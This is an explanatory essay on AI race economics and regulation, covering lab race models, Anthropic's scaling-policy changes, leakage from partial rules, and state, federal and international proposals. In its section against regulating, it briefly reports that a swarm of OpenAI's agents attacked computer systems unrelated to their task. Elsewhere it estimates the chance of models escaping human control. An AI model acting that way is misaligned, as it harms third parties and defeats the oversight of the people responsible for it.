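Limits on resources such as computing power are harder to judge. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it raises the risk of disaster only when there are more firms than the critical number. Below that number, extra resources can reduce the risk, because firms can pursue both speed and safety. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few leading developers, even if it applied to all of them.

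Economists disagree about how the number of racers matters. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), additional players reduce recklessness, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable. If that is right, whether a rule covers the most reckless developer matters more than how many developers it covers.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what one company's restraint can achieve in a model of three labs. Each lab divides its computing power between research, safety and customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan uses illustrative inputs, taking a 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and setting the strength of the incentive to win the prize so that racing labs spend half their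 computing power on research.

A lab in this race accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Labs acting together would accept a month's delay if it lowered H by at least 0.0025, enough to offset the loss from waiting. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083. Of the difference, 0.005 arises because each lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds, and 0.075 comes from the prize.

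Suppose one lab then cuts research to 0.06% of its computing, the level the three would choose together. Its rivals also cut back, but only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If the rivals had not responded, it would have fallen to about 61%, so most of the improvement comes from the lab's own restraint. If a common rule held all three labs to 0.06%, the chance would be 6%. If one lab cuts to 10% instead, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do the same.

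Rivals can also respond by speeding up. When one lab slows slightly, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. But in a field of three or more, better odds also bring them closer to an even chance of winning, where each month of lead is worth more. Gan shows that with N labs, the incentive for caution is stronger if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value a surviving lab has without it. The threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. If one of two equal labs slows slightly, the other therefore always slows too, but in a larger field the others may speed up unless the prize is very large.

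Firms' ability to see what their rivals are doing also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can keep to a safe pace without a government. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or a safe pace can be stable, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. A safe pace is harder to sustain when a firm's new capabilities take longer to become visible, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

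Even under the safe pattern, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. This need not be alarming in this model, because danger depends only on the more advanced firm, but it would matter more if the follower were also more careless. Followers may also choose to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes delay entry to learn from rivals' experiments. In that case, a rule that delayed the first mover might also delay the rest.

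Restraint is therefore most likely to spread when a disaster would hurt every competing company, there are few rivals, and they can see one another's progress. A company that slows down alone mostly gives up its lead if it has many rivals or if the risk falls only on the company that takes it.

There is some experimental evidence, though it fits the second situation better than the first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The player in front at the end won a prize. A winner who had made unsafe choices might lose everything, with a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338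 participants in 172 pairs.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one (a logit coefficient of 0.86), and 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in models that let the effects interact (0.61 to 0.64). In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient was only 0.28 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

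The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the raw comparison, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one full model (p = 0.048) and a fifth in the other (p = 0.113). But when the participant had just made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one, a larger lead raised the estimated odds. Only the risk-taker could suffer a setback, so the experiment cannot show whether rivals would have slowed down together if they had shared the danger.

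### Rules for one risk among several

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If effort on one task makes another harder, rewarding the first draws effort away from the second. If it makes the other easier, rewarding the first increases effort on both.

The same reasoning applies to a company that faces a rule on one risk but not on another. Let a be its effort on the regulated risk and b its effort on the other. Each unit of effort is worth v to the company, perhaps because it protects the company's reputation, and the total cost is (a² + b²)/2 + kab. The company's best choice of b is v − ka, so each extra unit of a that the rule demands changes b by −k.

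Suppose k is 0.5 and v is 3. Without a rule, the company puts 2 units of effort into each risk. A rule that requires 3 units on the first risk lowers effort on the second to 1.5. Overall harm rises if a unit of effort on the second risk prevents more than twice as much harm as a unit on the first. This is the λρ test with k in place of λ. If k is −0.5 and v is 1, the company again starts with 2 units on each risk, but the same rule raises effort on the second to 2.5.

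Among AI developers, k is likely to be positive where two kinds of safety work compete for the same scarce people. Specialists who spend a month testing whether a model helps with biological weapons cannot spend that month testing whether it deceives its operators. Shared tools tend to lower k. For example, protecting a model against theft helps with every danger that a stolen copy would pose, not only the one the rule targets.

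Holmström and Milgrom also concluded that an employer who cannot measure an important task may do better to weaken the rewards for the tasks it can measure. In their example, paying teachers by test scores may lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. Another remedy is to give the tasks to different people. For AI, this would be a reason to have separate teams and budgets for risks that are hard to test, so that pressure to pass the easier tests doesn't divert staff and money from them.

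A rule aimed at one risk can also create another directly. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener called this a risk trade-off in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. For instance, American clean-air law required oxygen-rich additives in petrol in smoggy areas. Many refiners used MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks and contaminated groundwater. Side effects can be good too, as when burning less coal to limit climate change also reduces soot.

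The closest AI results come from theoretical models, not from data on what companies do. When *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* adds performance to its model, the developer exceeds the safety floor if improving safety and performance together costs less than improving them separately. If it costs more, the developer and the specialist tend to focus on one each. The paper suggests its results may hold for other pairs of attributes linked in a similar way, which could include two different risks.

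In Gan's model, a safety rule leaves speed unregulated. If a rule makes every lab raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs also shift computing from customers to research, raising research's share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%. Labs also speed up when safety methods improve. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once the labs sped up. The added speed cancels about a quarter of the gain, well short of making the better methods backfire.

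Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers internal safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, audits that lead labs to do more safety work can lower the risk, but each lab still gains about as much as before from going faster. Combining the 25% safety share with a joint limit on research would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

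## How the argument is used for broader, narrower or no AI rules

People use second-best reasoning about AI to reach conflicting conclusions. Some use it to argue against unilateral regulation, and some against any regulation. Others conclude that rules should cover every developer, and still others that a narrow rule can work if governments also deal with the developers it leaves out.

### Against acting alone

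Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy set out the safeguards that more capable models would need, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on several developers. According to the policy, if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

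This argument assumes that rivals would carry on, that they would be less careful, and that a company must stay near the frontier to do valuable safety research. The last assumption adds a term to the λρ test. If a pause avoids harm worth ch inside the company, and the research it gives up would have prevented harm worth R, pausing raises total harm when

λρ + R/(ch) > 1.

Suppose rivals take over half of the paused activity and are as careful as the company that paused. Then λρ is 0.5, and the pause does net harm only if the lost research is worth more than half of the harm that the pause avoids. Anthropic gives no figures for these quantities, and says only that a pause "could" leave the world less safe and that the situation has not yet arisen. That is a fair reason not to promise to pause regardless of what rivals do, but it does not show that any particular pause would do harm.

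In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its competitors, for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If it has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety, delaying if necessary. It makes no promise for a close race against a careless rival, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. These promises follow the logic of displacement, since a delay moves little activity to others when no rival is close enough to take it over.

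Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old commitment always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new policy therefore mainly changes the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might relax, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead.

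Williams and Freund worry that this gives up a useful signal. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments to act, whereas admitting to unacceptable risk in a report while carrying on would not. They still think dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company would not honour. They add that if Anthropic believes this is a collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation.

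Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and that endorsing "race logic" will make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. This could matter a great deal if companies decide whether to race based on what they expect of each other, as they sometimes do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Mowshowitz also quotes the researcher known as davidad, who defends the change. Davidad thinks that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024 as small steps towards a multilateral agreement, but that such an agreement is no longer plausible.

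Anthropic's record is evidence that going first can work. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, and say these frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing, so this is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy a pause.

### Judging risk against competitors

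If a rival already offers a dangerous capability with weak safeguards, a company may decide that relaxing its own safeguards would add little risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit versions of this idea in the safety frameworks of at least six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

They show how many assumptions the idea depends on. A company would have to assess its rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, even though it struggles to assess its own. For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Accidents depend on how many people use unsafe models, so a second unsafe model with its own users adds harm. A second unsafe model also raises the risk of loss of control.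 If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

Small increases also add up. If six companies in turn each accept a 5% rise in total risk because it looks minor, total risk rises by about a third, and after a second round it is about 80% above where it started. OpenAI's framework limits this by requiring the company to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. Two companies that both followed such a rule could not lead each other to keep weakening their safeguards, but a third that ignored it could lead both to weaken theirs almost to its own level.

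### Conditional offers and small steps

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company expects it would slow or temporarily pause AI development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They say that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less", because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation they want. They admit that verification would be difficult, since training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, it wanted democratic governments to set the rules and did not want any single lab or interest group to decide the pace.

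Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) observes that some people who seem to be giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. If they mean it, each should prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, and the main obstacle is doubt about what the others will do.

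A temporary pause could also help bring about an agreement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan borrowed, thinks the US should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious. If talks failed, he would have the US resume as slowly as it safely could (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The λρ test leaves out this possible benefit of a pause. Suppose a pause adds 5 units of harm through displacement, but an international deal would prevent 100. The pause is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a deal by more than five percentage points. Whether it would do so depends on Chinese politics, which the theory of the second best does not address.

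Smaller unilateral steps put less of a company's lead at risk. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait in place would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic also delayed a training run by six weeks while continuing its research, and Lifland thinks this delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. These effects are modest, but a short wait gives rivals little advantage and lets a company try out a method that a law might later require.

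### Against regulating at all

The same reasoning appears in arguments that American rules would give China the lead. Leavy (2026) makes this case in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was calling for a slower pace, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. But he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

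Having no rules is much harder to justify, because a government would need to show that every available rule does more harm than good, including rules that burden developers little. A long halt to training might make the US lose its lead, but a duty to report accidents seems unlikely to.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the broader claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that governments which give up safety rules to win a race get little in return, because leads in AI do not last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also expects deregulation to weaken national security, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. But his point about short leads also weakens the case for slowing down alone, because a country with a lead of only a few months could lose it quickly if it did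 so.

China also regulates AI at home, with binding rules for recommendation algorithms since 2022 and for synthetic media and public generative AI services since 2023. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. These rules have not stopped Chinese developers from competing. They are weaker evidence that China would restrain frontier training, because they deal largely with content and public order, and the 2023 rules for generative AI exempt research that a company does not offer to the public.

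Repealing a rule is also piecemeal policy, because it removes one constraint while unpriced risk, racing and market power remain. Anyone who opposes a partial rule on second-best grounds therefore has to meet the same standard of proof when proposing to repeal one.

Repealing a harmful rule can also increase harm. The cap in the earlier example cut covered activity by ten units but raised total harm by 5, because half of that activity moved to outsiders who were three times as harmful. Suppose the government then repeals the cap, but the outsiders have built up staff, computing power and loyal customers, so only one of their five units returns to the covered developers. The five units that had disappeared also return to the covered developers. Covered developers therefore gain six units and outsiders lose one, so total harm rises by another 3.

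Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, raises the same problem. In 2025 some American politicians tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Later proposals offer something in exchange. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would pre-empt state AI laws, before he and Lori Trahan agreed on a wide-ranging frontier safety bill.

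Such an exchange could improve safety if the federal rule is stronger and works from the day the state rules end. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework describes pre-emption in far more detail than the danger thresholds, measurement methods and assessors the new system would depend on. If Congress enacted the pre-emption provisions first, it could remove the state rules before their replacements were ready. Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, according to passages in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

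### For rules that cover everyone

If partial rules push activity towards careless developers, the natural response is to cover those developers too. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Lifland thinks the last step is essential, because he expects safe development to need many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

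Wider coverage usually reduces leakage, as it does in the carbon models. But a wide rule is still incomplete if anyone remains outside it, so the theorem does not guarantee that it beats a narrow one. Suppose there are three groups of developers. Each unit of activity causes a harm of 1 in the careful group, 1.5 in the middling group and 4 in the careless group:

| Rule | Activity that moves | Change in total harm |
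|---|---|---|
| Cuts 10 units from the careful group | Half, to the middling group | −2.5 |
| Cuts 10 units from each of the careful and middling groups | Half, to the careless group | +15 |
| The same wide rule | A fifth, to the careless group | −9 |

The wide rule does better than the narrow one only if less than about 28% of the lost activity moves. This is quite possible, since the last outsiders may have little computing power, but they may also be the hardest to watch. For example, an international agreement covering every commercial laboratory could push some work into secret military projects.

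A coalition of democracies would leave out many countries besides China. The Toda Peace Institute points out that developing countries are among the most exposed to AI-enabled biological and cyber attacks because their health systems and computer defences are weaker. It doubts that they would cooperate with rules that others wrote for them.

Incomplete coverage can also be a reason to make some rules stricter. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most powerful AI guard their models against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not need to treat one another as threats. If a major power stays outside, everyone else therefore needs better security than they would under a universal agreement. Using the security standard suited to full coverage would then be the kind of mistake that Lipsey and Lancaster described.

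### For narrow rules with corrections

The first American frontier AI laws are narrow by design. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the most duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect in January 2027. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, both laws bind only model developers, whereas an abandoned Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have covered computing providers and auditors.

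These laws mainly require companies to publish plans and report serious incidents, so they are unlikely to shift much activity elsewhere. The bigger worry is that the thresholds will miss dangerous models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that rules based on the scale of training may become less effective as companies improve models in other ways, such as by using more computing power when the models answer.

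Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that lawmakers regulate large developers as companies instead of regulating each model above a certain size. The rules might apply to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. They would cover models that a company uses only internally and company-wide practices such as security. They would also be harder to avoid, because a company can split up a training run more easily than it can hide most of its budget. But they could miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, perhaps by starting from someone else's open-weight model.

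If a rule's coverage can widen, developers outside it have less to gain from the activity it displaces, since growing may bring them under it. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the state law's definitions. Widening coverage works only if regulators notice a dangerous model before its developer publishes the weights.

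Governments can also use access to their markets to press other countries to regulate AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international body that would certify countries, instead of individual companies, if they enforce minimum safety standards on their own developers. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling them specialised chips. Uncertified countries would have fewer customers and less computing power, which would give their governments a reason to join. The threat would be weaker against a country with a large home market and its own chips, and customs checks cannot stop people from downloading a model.

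Amodei's plan also relies on limiting outsiders' resources. He would require all frontier companies in the US to accept testing and embedded evaluators, and he would use export controls to keep chips from China while seeking cooperation on safety. This answers the objection about China more directly than the one about smaller developers, since the duties would fall on frontier companies.

Sometimes a rule spreads to other countries without any agreement between them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because companies often follow EU standards worldwide. It is strongest when the market is too valuable to leave, the regulator can enforce strict rules, and making separate versions for different places costs too much. For AI, the cost of separate versions depends on the rule. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a company that must change how it trains for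 Europe may well sell the same model everywhere. But it can add a label or block certain answers for European users alone at little cost.

A company can also keep a product out of a regulated market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new version of its Llama model in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. When a company does this, the rule does not make the version released elsewhere any safer.
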